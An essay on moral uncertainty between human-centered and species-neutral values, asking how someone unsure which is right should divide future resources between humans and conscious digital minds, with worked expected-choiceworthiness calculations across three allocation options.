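# Deciding between human-centered and species-neutral value under moral uncertainty

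## The two views and the choice they disagree about

Human-centered and species-neutral views of value disagree about whether anything important would be lost if minds that could live at least as well as humans took humanity's place. The question matters in practice because conscious artificial minds, if anyone builds them, could compete with people for energy, land and whatever else a good future requires. *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (Erler, 2024) traces the idea that such minds might be welcome replacements to Hans Moravec in 1988 and Marvin Minsky in 1994. "Successors" here means artificial minds that could take over the resources and the future now open to humanity.

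Some people are sure that handing the future to humanity's successors would be a catastrophe, while others are sure it could be good. Deciding what to do is harder for someone who thinks either side might be right.

A human-centered view is any view on which human survival or flourishing has a value or claim that successors' welfare cannot replace. Some people reach such a view through conservatism about value, which Mogensen (2023) sets out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*. G. A. Cohen held that people have reason to keep a valuable thing even when they could replace it with something of greater value. Johann Frick applies this idea to humanity, which he takes to be valuable in itself because of its unique intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities. Others start from attachment. A mother would not exchange her children for cleverer and kinder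 ones, and she sees no mistake in that; people may have a similar attachment to their own species. Someone with a human-centered view can grant that artificial minds have moral standing and matter a great deal, yet still deny that their happiness makes up for the end of humanity.

The impartial, or species-neutral, view is that equal welfare counts equally, whatever kind of being has it. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) cites a principle of this kind, that two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if one runs on neurons and the other on silicon. People who hold the view often compare a preference for humans as such with older preferences for one's own race. In *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, Shiller argues that people should greatly improve the well-being of future generations where they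 can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, even if their choice changes who those future beings are. Human lives fall well short of the best lives possible, and resources are finite, so he concludes that the decent course would be to let artificial beings inherit those resources. He rules out force and killing, and envisions the human population dwindling gradually over generations. Critics treat the same reasoning as grounds for rejecting utilitarianism. *Eigenism* (2026), a work on ethics for a shared human-AI future, objects that if the resources for one fragile human life could support many contented digital minds, utilitarianism implies that humanity should replace itself.

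The human-centered view leaves open what counts as human. Mogensen imagines a future without human bodies but with billions of minds that began as scans of human brains and kept a human psychology. Many people would hesitate to call that extinction. The impartial view leaves open whether anyone has reason to create new happy beings. The philosopher Jan Narveson thought not, and his slogan was that morality is about making people happy, not about making happy people. The version of the impartial view that matters most below is total utilitarianism, which counts new lives and ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare. The successors discussed below are minds that would not count as human on any version of the human-centered view.

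### Moral and factual uncertainty

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who is morally uncertain, meaning unsure which moral view is right, might have a credence of 0.6 in the human-centered view and 0.4 in the impartial view.

Moral uncertainty differs from uncertainty about the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates factual uncertainty with a doctor, Jill, whose patient has a skin complaint. One drug will help but not cure him. Of two others, one will cure him completely and the other will kill him, and Jill cannot tell which is which. She knows what would be good for her patient and is uncertain only about what the drugs do. *Moral Uncertainty*, by MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, gives the example of Alice, who has £20. It would buy a pleasant restaurant meal or four bed nets that would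 protect eight children from malaria for two years. Alice knows all of this, but she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, so she does not know whether she may eat out, and more research on bed nets would not tell her.

Disputes about artificial successors tend to mix a moral question with factual ones. The moral question is whether successors' lives count equally. The factual questions are whether successors would be conscious and whether they would live well, though answering them depends heavily on philosophy of mind. Somebody who opposes replacement only because they believe machines feel nothing does not hold a human-centered view. The impartial view would usually also give no value to a universe of unfeeling machines, since it would contain no welfare. A simple test of whether an objection is moral is whether it still holds if we assume that the successors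 are conscious and happy.

Shiller assumes that people will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness, and admits that he cannot properly defend this assumption in his paper. His principle about future generations is separate, and a reader could accept either without the other. Someone with a credence of 0.5 in the impartial view and 0.6 that successors would be conscious and live well should have a credence of only 0.3 in both, if the two questions are independent. Reporting a single figure for "how likely it is that AI successors would be as good as us" would hide how much of the doubt comes from each question.

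*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) provides the fullest evidence on specialists' factual expectations. It reports a February and March 2025 survey of 67 people, including digital minds researchers, AI and policy researchers, philosophers and professional forecasters. The survey defined a "digital mind" as a computer system capable of subjective experience, with a capacity for welfare at least roughly as high as a typical human's. The median estimates were a 90% chance that such minds are possible in principle and a 73% chance that anyone will ever create one. The median estimates for the chance of one being created were 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

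Caviola and Saad then asked the participants to suppose that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system and would exist by 2040. The participants estimated how long it would take for all digital minds together to have as much capacity for welfare as a given number of humans. The median answers were one year for a thousand humans, five years for a billion and ten years for a trillion. The average for a billion humans was much higher, at 89 years even without those who answered "never", because a few people expected growth to take centuries or more.

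A being that is capable of welfare can also suffer. Most participants expected the net welfare of digital minds to be neutral or positive ten years after the first one is created, but 20% expected it to be negative. They mentioned mistreatment, painful training, and designers who would care about little besides usefulness. So it is a substantial assumption that successors live good lives.

Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably over-represents people who find digital minds plausible or important. Other surveys provide a partial check. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) cites a survey of 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the US public, whose median estimates of the chance of AI subjective experience by 2034 were 25–30%, fairly close to the specialists' figures. Respondents to a 2026 survey by Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers seem more skeptical. According to *We Built a Mirror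 and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026), 39% picked future AI systems as a group with some conscious members, and 6% picked current ones. But respondents could only tick groups and had no way to express uncertainty, so someone who thought conscious AI 40% likely might well have left the box empty.

Mogensen also argues, in an interview that Qureshi and Wiblin summarize, that consciousness may be neither necessary nor sufficient for moral consideration. Most of Caviola and Saad's participants thought otherwise. Their median estimate of the chance that a computer could have welfare without any capacity for experience was 10%, though many had plainly not considered the question before.

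The worked case assumes that the successors are conscious and live good lives, in order to isolate the moral question. Anyone who doubts this assumption can add the factual uncertainty back afterwards.

### The worked case

Shulman and Bostrom use the term *super-beneficiary* for a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources. The term is a less pejorative name for Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imagined creature that gains so much from others' losses that utilitarianism seems to demand that everyone else be sacrificed to it. Digital minds could qualify in several ways at once. They are easy to copy, need no food or housing, and could run thousands of times faster than a brain, and designers could make them more prone to pleasure than humans are. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's illustrations, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month keeps ten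 digital minds going for a year, which is 120 times as much life.

Participants in the 2025 survey doubted that individual super-beneficiaries would account for much digital welfare. Caviola and Saad asked what share of it, ten years after the first digital mind, would belong to individuals with more than a thousand times a human's capacity for welfare. The median answer was 7.5% and the most common was zero. The case does not depend only on such individuals, because a vast population of ordinary minds, each needing very few resources to run, would also turn resources into welfare far more efficiently than humans do.

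Suppose, then, that such minds are possible, and that someone can influence how the resources of the future are divided. Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies:

- **A:** all resources go to humans.
- **B:** all resources go to super-beneficiaries.
- **C:** 99.99% go to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans.

They say C is about 99.99% as good as B on total utilitarianism, because welfare rises in proportion to the resources that efficient minds receive. Withholding one ten-thousandth of the resources from those minds therefore loses about one ten-thousandth of the value.

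Their second rating is more surprising. From an ordinary human perspective, C may be at least 90% as desirable as A, because digital minds would make possible an economy many orders of magnitude larger than today's. If total wealth grew a billionfold, 0.01% of it would still be a hundred thousand times what the whole world has now, and people could be safe and rich on that. Such a view is *satiable*, meaning that a small share of resources nearly satisfies it and more resources add little.

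Shulman and Bostrom offer the 90% as a judgment, without deriving it. Only a quite strongly satiable view would give a figure that high. Suppose every tenfold increase in human wealth adds the same amount of value, which is already a steep form of diminishing returns. Humans under C have a ten-thousandth of what they have under A, so they are four tenfold steps lower. C would then score 0.9 only if A were forty such steps above the view's zero point, which is an enormous distance. The rating makes better sense if, on the ordinary view, most of the value lies in humanity continuing securely and in comfort, and further riches add little. Humans would have that security and comfort under C, provided the arrangement held.

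The table shows each view's verdict as *choiceworthiness*, a number for how strongly a moral theory favors an option. In each numerical row, the view's best option scores 1 and its worst scores 0. Two other forms of the human-centered view appear below the two views that Shulman and Bostrom discuss.

| View | A: all to humans | B: all to digital minds | C: 99.99% to digital minds, 0.01% to humans |
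|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial (total utilitarian) | 0 | 1 | 0.9999 |
| Human-centered, satiable | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Human-centered, linear | 1 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| Human-centered, prohibition | permitted | forbidden | permitted, if humanity survives |

The zeros are a simplification. A total utilitarian would see plenty of value in option A, which contains many prosperous human lives. If digital minds were 120 times as efficient as humans, A would be worth 1/120 of B, or about 0.008. Rounding is harmless in this row because each unit of resources that moves to digital minds adds the same amount of value, so C lies 99.99% of the way from A to B however efficient they are. Rounding matters more in the satiable row. Someone who holds that view might find some value in B, perhaps because the successors would remember human history and carry on human art. If B were worth 0.2 on a scale where A is 1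 and C is 0.9, C would lie 87.5% of the way from B to A instead of 90%. Across the table, a 1 in one row need not stand for the same amount of value as a 1 in another.

### Three human-centered views

The satiable form is probably closest to what most people have in mind. Mogensen notes that the conservative attitude would explain why people commonly care about humanity continuing into the far future, but not about making the population at any given time as large as possible. Somebody who thinks this way loses only a little under C.

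The linear form adds up welfare as total utilitarianism does, but counts only humans. More resources mean more human lives, and no number of lives is enough, so C is worth a ten-thousandth of A. On this view, a planet or a galaxy of comfortable people makes up for very little of the loss, because nearly all the people who could have existed never will.

The third form forbids replacing humanity, whatever the gain. It is a constraint on action and does not weigh amounts of value against each other, so no ordinary number for B represents it faithfully. Any finite penalty would imply that a large enough gain in successors' welfare could justify the replacement. Whether this form permits C depends on what counts as replacing humanity. If people survive with a secure future of their own, C may be acceptable. Someone with a stricter view might say that a species with 0.01% of the resources has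 already handed over its future, and would forbid C too.

All three forms rank A highest, or at least permit it, and all three reject B. They differ sharply on C. Moving from A to C loses 0.1 on the satiable view and 0.9999 on the linear view, while the prohibition either permits the move or forbids it absolutely. The three forms therefore behave very differently under every method for deciding between moral views, so a person with a credence of 0.4 in "the human-centered view" can't act on that number until they divide it among the forms.

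## Whether moral uncertainty should change what one does

No view in the worked case ranks option C, which leaves humans a very small share of the resources, above both A and B. Total utilitarianism ranks B highest, and the satiable human-centered view ranks A highest. If people should do whatever the true moral view ranks highest, then someone unsure which of these two views is true should choose A or B, because C is wrong either way.

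The case for C therefore needs a sense of "should" that depends on a person's moral credences. Hedden's *Does MITE Make Right?* distinguishes this sense from two more familiar ones. Suppose a friend has a headache, and the pills in your bottle are rat poison, though you have every reason to think they are painkillers. You should not hand them over in the objective sense, but you should in the subjective sense, which depends on your beliefs about the facts. Hedden's "super-subjective" sense, or more plainly the *credence-relative* "should", also depends on your doubts about morality. Hedden and several other philosophers doubt that it has any useful role.

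### The analogy with factual uncertainty

The main argument for a credence-relative "should" starts from cases like that of Jill, a doctor choosing between three drugs. She should prescribe the one that is sure to help, even though she knows that one of the others would be better, because she doesn't know which. So when the facts are uncertain, people should sometimes choose an option they know is not the best.

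*Moral Uncertainty*, by MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, pairs the medical case with a moral one. Susan has a single vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human called Anne and a chimpanzee called Charlotte. The whole vial would let Anne live with 50 units of welfare, or Charlotte with 100. Splitting it would let both live with 49 each. Susan thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare counts for nothing and that it counts as much as human welfare. Splitting the vial achieves 49 of a possible 50 units on the first view and 98 of a possible 100 on the second. Giving it all to either patient risks a grave wrong and so seems reckless, even though Susan is certain that splitting it is slightly wrong. Option C has much the same structure.

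The argument from Jill to Susan also needs the premise that people should handle uncertainty in the same way whatever it is about. Mathematical truths could not have been otherwise, yet someone who has not worked out the thousandth digit of pi should still pay up to ten cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is a 7. So it can make sense to talk about the "chances" of fundamental moral truths even if they could not have been otherwise either. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord add that people often cannot tell whether their uncertainty is moral or empirical. Their example is a woman who is sure that it is wrong to eat a person but unsure whether chickens are persons. She does not know whether her doubt concerns what chickens can experience or what it takes to be a person. It would be strange if she had to find out before she could decide whether to eat chicken. Many people who wonder whether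 digital minds could be persons are probably in her position.

### Caring about rightness as such

Weatherson (2014) argues in *Running Risks Morally* that factual risks matter but moral risks do not. In one of his examples, Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and is nearly sure that an unmarked bottle contains sweetener, but it might contain arsenic, so she must not use it. In another, Martha is nearly sure that eating steak is permissible, and she is right. Weatherson thinks she may eat it. Because she does not value the cow's interests above her dinner, her only motive for refusing would be to avoid wrongdoing, whatever that turns out to be. Michael Smith had earlier called that motive a fetish. He thought good people care about honesty, fairness and their children's well-being, not only about doing what is right.

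Weatherson draws a parallel with self-interest. In his example, Bob thinks that appreciating beauty probably isn't part of a good life, but might be. Bob walks home rather than stop at an art gallery he knows he won't enjoy, and Weatherson finds this perfectly rational. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that the visit would take up time Bob could enjoy more. If he instead had two equally long and tiring routes home, one of them past fine architecture, they think he should take that one. Anyone who already agrees with Weatherson may not share that intuition.

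A better reply, from Sepielli's *Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation* (2016), is that people can be moved directly by things that only might matter. Someone may drive to a store that she does not believe is open, because it might be. In the same way, someone with a credence of 0.5 that animal suffering matters can be moved by the suffering, though less strongly than if she were sure. Smith himself, in later work, held that the force of a moral judgment depends partly on how confident the person is. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord add that it is no vice to care about rightness as well, because someone who didn't care at all whether her actions were right would have no reason to change her concerns when she discovered that they were misplaced.

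The objection has little force against someone who chooses C, because she can care both about people having a secure future and about vast numbers of minds living happily, and C provides for both. Weatherson also allows that people can reasonably avoid an action because it might be cowardly or amount to free-riding, since those are particular faults and not wrongness in the abstract. Betraying one's own kind and excluding others out of prejudice are particular faults too, so even on his terms the risk of either could count in the decision.

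Weatherson has a stronger case against the crude principle that it is wrong to do anything that might be wrong when a safe alternative exists. Anyone who believed this and knew her own mind could never be merely unsure whether eating meat is wrong, because any doubt would make it definitely wrong. Sepielli also rejects arguments that consider only whether an action might be wrong, and says that one must ask how wrong it might be. The crude principle does not apply in the worked case, because no option is safe. Even A, which the argument "Replacing humanity might be terrible, so let's not risk it" treats as safe, wastes nearly everything on the impartial view. Catholic theologians debated similar principles centuries ago. "Rigorists" condemned any action that might be a sin, so they would have had to condemn A, B and C. "Laxists" excused any action that might not be a sin, which would excuse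 A and B, but not C if total utilitarianism and the satiable view are the only views under consideration.

Hedden argues that the reasons for having a subjective "should" do not extend to moral uncertainty. One reason is that people sometimes cannot know the relevant facts. Nobody can tell poison from painkillers by thinking harder, whereas people may be able to discover moral truths by reasoning alone. But people can also work out the thousandth digit of pi by reasoning alone, and someone who has not yet done so can still bet on it sensibly. Moral truths are harder to work out, because there is no agreed procedure for finding them. Another reason is that people need guidance. Hedden says that an uncertain person already has ordinary moral and epistemic reasons to keep thinking. That is good advice for someone who has time, but he offers nothing more to someone who must divide the resources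 now.

### Blame and sincere conviction

Harman (2015) argues in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty* that what people should do does not depend on their moral credences. If it did, someone certain of a false moral view should act on it, and nobody could blame him for doing as he should. But Max, who works for a Mafia family and is convinced that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people to protect its finances, is plainly to blame. In Harman's view, what people should do usually depends on their beliefs about the facts and on which moral view is true.

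Harman's most awkward example for anyone who favors hedging involves a smaller wrong. A father has promised to teach his daughter to drive, as he taught her twin brother. After listening to a speaker who says that teaching a woman to drive is a grave wrong, he has a 10% credence that this is true. If the wrong would be grave enough, hedging requires him to break his promise. Harman thinks that he should teach her, and that she could rightly resent him if he refused.

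MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord agree that certainty alone excuses nobody. They excuse Susan because she considered all the evidence and moral arguments she could and still could not tell which action was right. They also distinguish between assessing whether a person's choices fit her moral beliefs and assessing whether those beliefs are true. Harman would answer that some versions of Max have thought about morality as much as most people do, have taken the arguments against them seriously, and are still to blame.

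Sepielli (2017), in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, replies differently, using *epistemic* probabilities. On this account, people who call a moral view probably false are expressing their own confidence about it, not reporting the confidence of the person they are judging. So neither Max's certainty nor Bob's 10% credence settles what he should do. This seems the most promising answer to both examples, but it means that a credence no longer counts just because somebody has it. People who want to hedge between the two views of humanity's future must therefore first ask how much credence each view deserves. Both have serious defenders, unlike the view that women should not drive.

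Harman's own account of blame also gives fairly little reason to blame someone for choosing C. She holds that people are blameworthy when they care too little about what actually matters. Someone who chooses C to provide for both humans and successors has shown considerable concern for whichever turns out to matter more.

Another worry is that hedging may lead to an endless regress. Its supporters disagree about how to hedge, so an uncertain person might need a rule for choosing between their rules, then another rule above that. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that human doubts run out after a few levels, and that every theory must at some point impose a standard even on people who don't accept it. Weatherson agrees that some standard must apply regardless of what people believe, so the regress does not decide between the two views. But he would rather that standard concerned what is really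 valuable than be a technical rule for handling uncertainty.

On balance, the case for a credence-relative "should" looks good. Susan's choice is hard to explain without one, and the objection about motives that Weatherson and Hedden both raise largely fails. This does not settle how the credences should affect the choice.

### Rules that do not hedge

The simplest rules don't compare amounts of value across moral views, which is an advantage if such comparisons are meaningless. Under *My Favorite Theory*, people follow the moral view in which they have the most credence. Under *My Favorite Option*, they choose the option most likely to be permissible, where an option is permissible on a view if no other option ranks higher on that view. The table shows what each rule recommends in the worked case when credence is split almost evenly.

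| Credences | My Favorite Theory | My Favorite Option |
|---|---|---|
| Satiable human-centered 51%, impartial 49% | A | A |
| Impartial 51%, satiable human-centered 49% | B | B |
| Impartial 51%, in ten variants of 5.1% each; satiable human-centered 49% | A | B |
| Human-centered 51%, made up of satiable 25%, linear 16% and prohibition 10%; impartial 49% | B | A |

The first two rows show that both rules ignore the stakes. A shift of two percentage points transfers the entire future from humans to digital minds. Neither rule picks C, even though moving from A to C would sacrifice only a tenth of what the satiable view has at stake and secure 99.99% of what the impartial view has at stake. Someone could still defend A in the first row by arguing that the satiable view has at least roughly ten times as much at stake as the impartial view, but neither rule's choice depends on whether that is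 true.

The last two rows show that My Favorite Theory depends on how one counts theories. Suppose the ten impartial variants differ only over how to compare very brief lives with very long ones. All ten rank B first, so B still has 51% of the person's credence, but each variant has only 5.1%. The human-centered view, at 49%, is now the single theory with the most credence, and the rule switches to A. Dividing the human-centered view into its three forms has the opposite effect. My Favorite Option avoids this problem because it adds up all the credence that supports each option.

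Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defend an amended form of My Favorite Theory, which *Moral Uncertainty* sets out and criticizes. One amendment deals with ties. A man split evenly between a radical pro-life view and a pro-choice view might sabotage an abortion clinic on Wednesday and punish himself for it on Thursday, following a favorite theory each time. Gustafsson and Torpman rule this out by forbidding him to follow whichever of the tied views he has violated most recently. Under another amendment, if the favorite theory permits every option, the person follows the next most credible theory. A natural extension would apply the same rule when the favorite theory permits several options but not all. Suppose someone's favorite view is the prohibition, in the form that permits both A and C, and her second is the impartial view. She would then use the impartial view to choose between A and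 C, and it favors C by a wide margin.

Gustafsson and Torpman count two theories as one if the person is certain never to face a choice on which the theories disagree. The ten variants would then merge only for someone certain never to face a choice that depended on how long lives last. Nobody could be certain of that while dividing resources among minds that designers can copy, speed up and switch off. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord object that real people would have a tiny credence in even their favorite theory. They imagine a woman with 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism, the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. If she follows her favorite theory, she must choose an option that utilitarianism recommends even though all 98 versions of prioritarianism condemn it.

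In unpublished work, Gustafsson answers that this objection relies on the principle that a conscientious person never does what she is almost certain is wrong when she is almost certain that an alternative is right. He argues that following this principle leads people into sequences of choices that are worse than others open to them. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord deny that they rely on the principle. It also conflicts with hedging, which can favor an option that is probably wrong when the alternative carries a grave enough risk.

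Gustafsson has also suggested grouping theories that share a scale of value, then following the group with the most credence. That might put the ten impartial variants back together. But the linear human-centered view adds up human welfare just as total utilitarianism does, so it might well land in the same group, even though the two disagree completely about B. A person's credence in a human-centered view would then count toward the group that favors giving the future to digital minds.

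### Loyalty to humanity

Someone devoted to humanity may refuse to weigh human-centered against species-neutral value by probability at all. A mother asked how probable it is that her children matter more than cleverer replacements might reasonably refuse to answer. Her love doesn't depend on a theory, and to give it a probability she would have to step outside the relationship and judge her children's claims impartially, as one hypothesis among several. The same applies to loyalty to humanity. Once it is treated as a 60% chance of a certain amount of value, a large enough population of happy successors may be able to outweigh it, so merely agreeing to calculate could mean abandoning that loyalty. A friend who would stay at 51% but leave at 49% is also not very loyal.

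An example from Weatherson supports part of this objection. Annie values her close relationship with her brother Jack. She receives evidence, almost certainly misleading, that he did something horrible, and becomes slightly more confident that he did. She still values the relationship just as much as before, so what people value need not shift with each small change in their credences.

Gloor (2022), in *Moral Uncertainty and Moral Realism Are in Tension*, raises the related possibility that some apparent moral uncertainty comes from having under-defined values. Someone who hesitates between humanity and its successors may be undecided about what she cares about most, rather than trying to estimate an unknown truth.

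The best answer distinguishes being loyal from what loyalty justifies. A mother can wonder whether her love would justify taking medicine from another woman's dying child without assigning a probability to that love. Harman's Max is as loyal as anyone could be, but his loyalty does not entitle him to kill. Likewise, a person can be wholly devoted to humanity and still doubt whether that devotion justifies option A, which leaves nothing for beings who could have lived wonderful lives. Her doubt does not commit her to the impartial view, since the view she finds most likely may be that partiality is basic and needs no impartial defense.

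Annie's example supports this answer too. Weatherson says that if Jack had done the horrible thing, she would not value the relationship. Her loyalty survives a small doubt, but it still depends on what Jack is like. If a person loyal to humanity might learn something, about successors or about people, that would convince her that loyalty required too much, she has some uncertainty to take into account. If nothing would convince her, she is certain, and methods for handling moral uncertainty don't apply to her. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord would tell her to be suspicious of that certainty, since in psychological studies people who claim to be 98% sure are wrong about 30% of the time. Those studies tested factual questions, but there is little reason to think that people judge their own reliability better in ethics.

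The objection is still partly right. Loyalty often works as a limit on what a person will do, and a method that can only represent it as a quantity of value will distort it. Gloor's undecided person is a harder case, because her 60% may measure how strongly humanity's side attracts her rather than how likely any view is to be true. If so, the analogy with Jill's drugs does not apply to her, though she could still have good reason to choose C as a compromise between two things she cares about.

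## Maximizing expected choiceworthiness

Susan's reason for splitting the vial depends on how wrong each option might be, which My Favorite Theory and My Favorite Option both ignore. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness takes it into account by averaging. A person scores each option on each moral theory, multiplies each score by her credence in that theory, adds up the results and chooses the option with the highest total:

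EC(X) = cr(T₁) × CW₁(X) + cr(T₂) × CW₂(X) + … + cr(Tₙ) × CWₙ(X)

Here X is an option, and T₁ to Tₙ are the theories she takes seriously. Her credence in the first theory is cr(T₁), and her credences add up to 1. CW₁(X) is the choiceworthiness of X on the first theory. EC(X) is the expected choiceworthiness of X, which is its average choiceworthiness across the theories, weighted by her credences.

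### Why take an average?

MacAskill and Ord (2018) point out in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* that philosophers often treated this rule as the default but offered little positive argument for it. The main argument is that people already use the same method for factual uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies it to Jill's three drugs by scoring a full cure at 100, a partial cure at 90 and the patient's death at −100. The safe drug scores 90. Each of the others has an even chance of curing or killing him, so each averages 0. If people should treat moral uncertainty as they treat factual uncertainty, they should average over theories in the same way. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord make only this conditional claim. If people should be averse to risk when the facts are uncertain, as some decision theorists think, they should be averse to moral risk as well.

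Expected choiceworthiness depends on both credence and stakes. Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, describe someone with 60% of her credence in theories on which one option is slightly better and the rest in theories on which it is vastly worse. If "slightly" is one unit and "vastly" is ten, the option's expected gain is 0.6 units and its expected loss is 4.

Splitting a theory into variants that score the options alike does not change the result. Ten variants of the impartial view with a credence of 5.1% each, all giving B the same score, contribute exactly as much to B's total as a single view with 51%. The rule also gives each option a single total, so it cannot favor one option over a second, the second over a third and the third over the first, as My Favorite Option can. Gustafsson gave up My Favorite Theory in 2022 because it can lead someone into a series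 of choices that is worse in expectation, on every theory she finds at all credible, than another series open to her. Someone who compares whole plans by expected choiceworthiness will never pick such a series, since a plan that scores lower on every theory also has lower expected choiceworthiness.

### What the scores have to mean

These advantages require that the sizes of differences between scores mean something within each theory, so that moving from A to C can lose a tenth of what moving from A to B would lose. *Moral Uncertainty* calls such theories interval-scale measurable. Temperature is measured on this kind of scale. Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit changes the zero and the size of a degree, but a gap that was twice as large as another remains twice as large.

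On the usual way of deriving scores from choices under risk, C's score of 0.9 means that someone certain of the satiable view should be indifferent between C for sure and a lottery with a 90% chance of A and a 10% chance of B. Many people who hold such a view would surely refuse the lottery, because it risks the end of humanity for wealth they hardly need. They should score C higher than 0.9, perhaps at 0.99 or more.

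The rule also needs a common unit across theories. Greaves and Ord show why with two populations, one of four people with 50 units of well-being each and one of sixteen people with 25 each. A theory that ranks populations by total well-being favors the larger by 200 units, and a theory that ranks them by average well-being favors the smaller by 25. With equal credence in both theories, the larger population scores 87.5 higher in expectation. But multiplying all of the averaging theory's scores by a million would change nothing it implies about these populations, and the smaller one would then score far higher in expectation. The theories' zero points do not need to match, because adding a constant to all of a theory's scores changes every option's expected score by the same amount.

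In the worked case, we need only one number to put both views in a common unit. This number, the *stakes ratio* k, is the gap between the best and worst options on the impartial view divided by the corresponding gap on the human-centered view. If k is 10, choosing A over B loses ten times as much on the impartial view as choosing B over A loses on the human-centered view. How to set k is a separate problem, but we can work out what the rule recommends for each value of k.

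### The thresholds for A, B and C

Let p be the credence in the satiable human-centered view and q the credence in the impartial view. Multiplying the impartial scores by k puts both views in the same unit:

- EC(A) = p × 1 + q × 0 = p
- EC(B) = p × 0 + q × k = qk
- EC(C) = 0.9p + 0.9999qk

C beats A when 0.9p + 0.9999qk > p, which requires k to be above about 0.1p/q. C beats B when 0.9p + 0.9999qk > qk, which requires k to be below 9,000p/q.

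When p and q are both 0.5, C has the highest expected choiceworthiness for any k between about 0.1 and 9,000. A has the highest below that range, and B has the highest above it. The table gives the totals for four values of k at these credences.

| k | A: all to humans | B: all to digital minds | C: 0.01% to humans | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.475 | A |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 | C |
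| 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 50.445 | C |
| 20,000 | 0.5 | 10,000 | 9,999.45 | B |

C wins so widely because it gives up little on either view compared with what it gains on the other. Moving from B to C, for instance, gives up a ten-thousandth of what is at stake on the impartial view and gains nine-tenths of what is at stake on the human-centered one.

Changing the credences moves the range, but its upper end is always about 90,000 times its lower end. With 90% credence in the human-centered view, C wins between 0.9 and 81,000. With 10%, it wins between about 0.011 and 1,000. A shift from 51% to 49% hardly matters here, whereas under My Favorite Theory it switches the whole future from one side to the other.

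Shulman and Bostrom consider someone who is unsure how much it matters to create new happy beings. Depending on how she handles this uncertainty, they say, she might conclude that all resources should go to super-beneficiaries even though she thinks this is probably not the best use of them, or that some should be set aside for existing humans even though she thinks it would probably be better not to. They find the second conclusion more plausible. In the worked case, maximizing expected choiceworthiness can produce both. Someone with only 10% credence in the impartial view should choose B if k is above 81,000, and someone with 90% credence should still choose C if k is below 1,000.

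The result does not depend much on the figure of 0.9 either. If C scored only 0.2 on the human-centered view, it would still win at equal credences for k between about 0.8 and 2,000.

### When more is always better

On the linear human-centered view, which adds up human welfare without limit, C scores only 0.0001. The totals for A and B are still p and qk, but C's is now 0.0001p + 0.9999qk. This is a weighted average of the other two totals, so it can't be higher than both, and C is never uniquely best. A is best when k is below p/q, B is best when k is above it, and all three options tie when k equals p/q.

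The rule therefore does not inherently favor compromise. If every unit of resources is worth the same as the last on both views, the side with the better claim to the first unit has the better claim to all of them. More generally, an intermediate option can win for some value of k only if its scores on the two views, each running from 0 to 1, total more than 1. C's scores total 1.8999 with the satiable view and exactly 1 with the linear one. Susan's split vial easily meets this condition, scoring 0.98 on the view that only human welfare counts and 0.96 on the view that both patients' welfare counts equally. In her case, the diminishing returns come from the drug, since half a vial does almost as much good as a whole one.

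A person may well have some credence in both human-centered views. Suppose she has credence 0.3 in the satiable view, 0.2 in the linear view and 0.5 in the impartial view, and that the two human-centered views have the same amount at stake. C then has the highest expected choiceworthiness when k is between about 0.46 and 5,400. Her credence in the linear view narrows this range, but it stays wide because she has 0.3 credence in the satiable view, which is easy to satisfy.

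Aversion to moral risk would make the rule favor compromise more. Suppose someone averages the square roots of the scores, so that each further unit of choiceworthiness counts for less. With equal credence in the linear and impartial views, C would then score highest for k between roughly 1 and 40,000. But square roots depend on where each theory's zero lies, so she would have to compare not only differences in choiceworthiness across theories, which is already hard, but also levels.

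### Partiality toward humans

MacAskill (2019), in *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, argues that moral uncertainty affects far more of ethics than the familiar debates over abortion and vegetarianism, and partiality is one of his examples. *Moral Uncertainty* makes the argument in terms of friends and family. Even someone confident that everyone's well-being matters equally should have some credence that her friends' well-being matters more, and almost none that strangers' matters more. So she should give her friends' interests some extra weight, though less than a convinced partialist would. If she has a credence of 0.3 that a friend's welfare counts five times as much as a stranger's, and 0.7 that they count equally, the friend's welfare should count 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.2 times as much, provided that a stranger's welfare has the same value on both views.

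The same reasoning seems to favor humans over artificial successors, but less strongly. It requires more credence that human welfare counts for more than that successors' welfare does, and here the two credences are closer. Someone who leans toward the impartial view may still think that human welfare might count for more, but Shulman and Bostrom also take seriously the possibility of *super-patients*, digital minds with greater moral status than humans. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.3 that humans count five times as much as successors, 0.2 that successors count five times as much as humans, and 0.5 that they count equally. Averaging gives each unit of human welfare a weight of 2.2 and each unit of successors' welfare 1.8, so the human advantage shrinks to a factor of about 1.2.

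Shulman and Bostrom also point out that partiality toward one's own community would not always favor humans. A digital mind that works as someone's adviser or assistant may be closer to that person than a human stranger on the other side of the world.

Extra weight of this kind would not protect humans in the worked case anyway. If digital minds get 120 times as much life from the same energy, then even with human life weighted 2.2 times as heavily, giving them the energy does more than fifty times as much good. An impartial person who applied this weight would favor humans when both groups stood to gain about equally, but she would still choose B. C is the better option only if human survival or security has a value that can mostly be achieved with a small share of resources.

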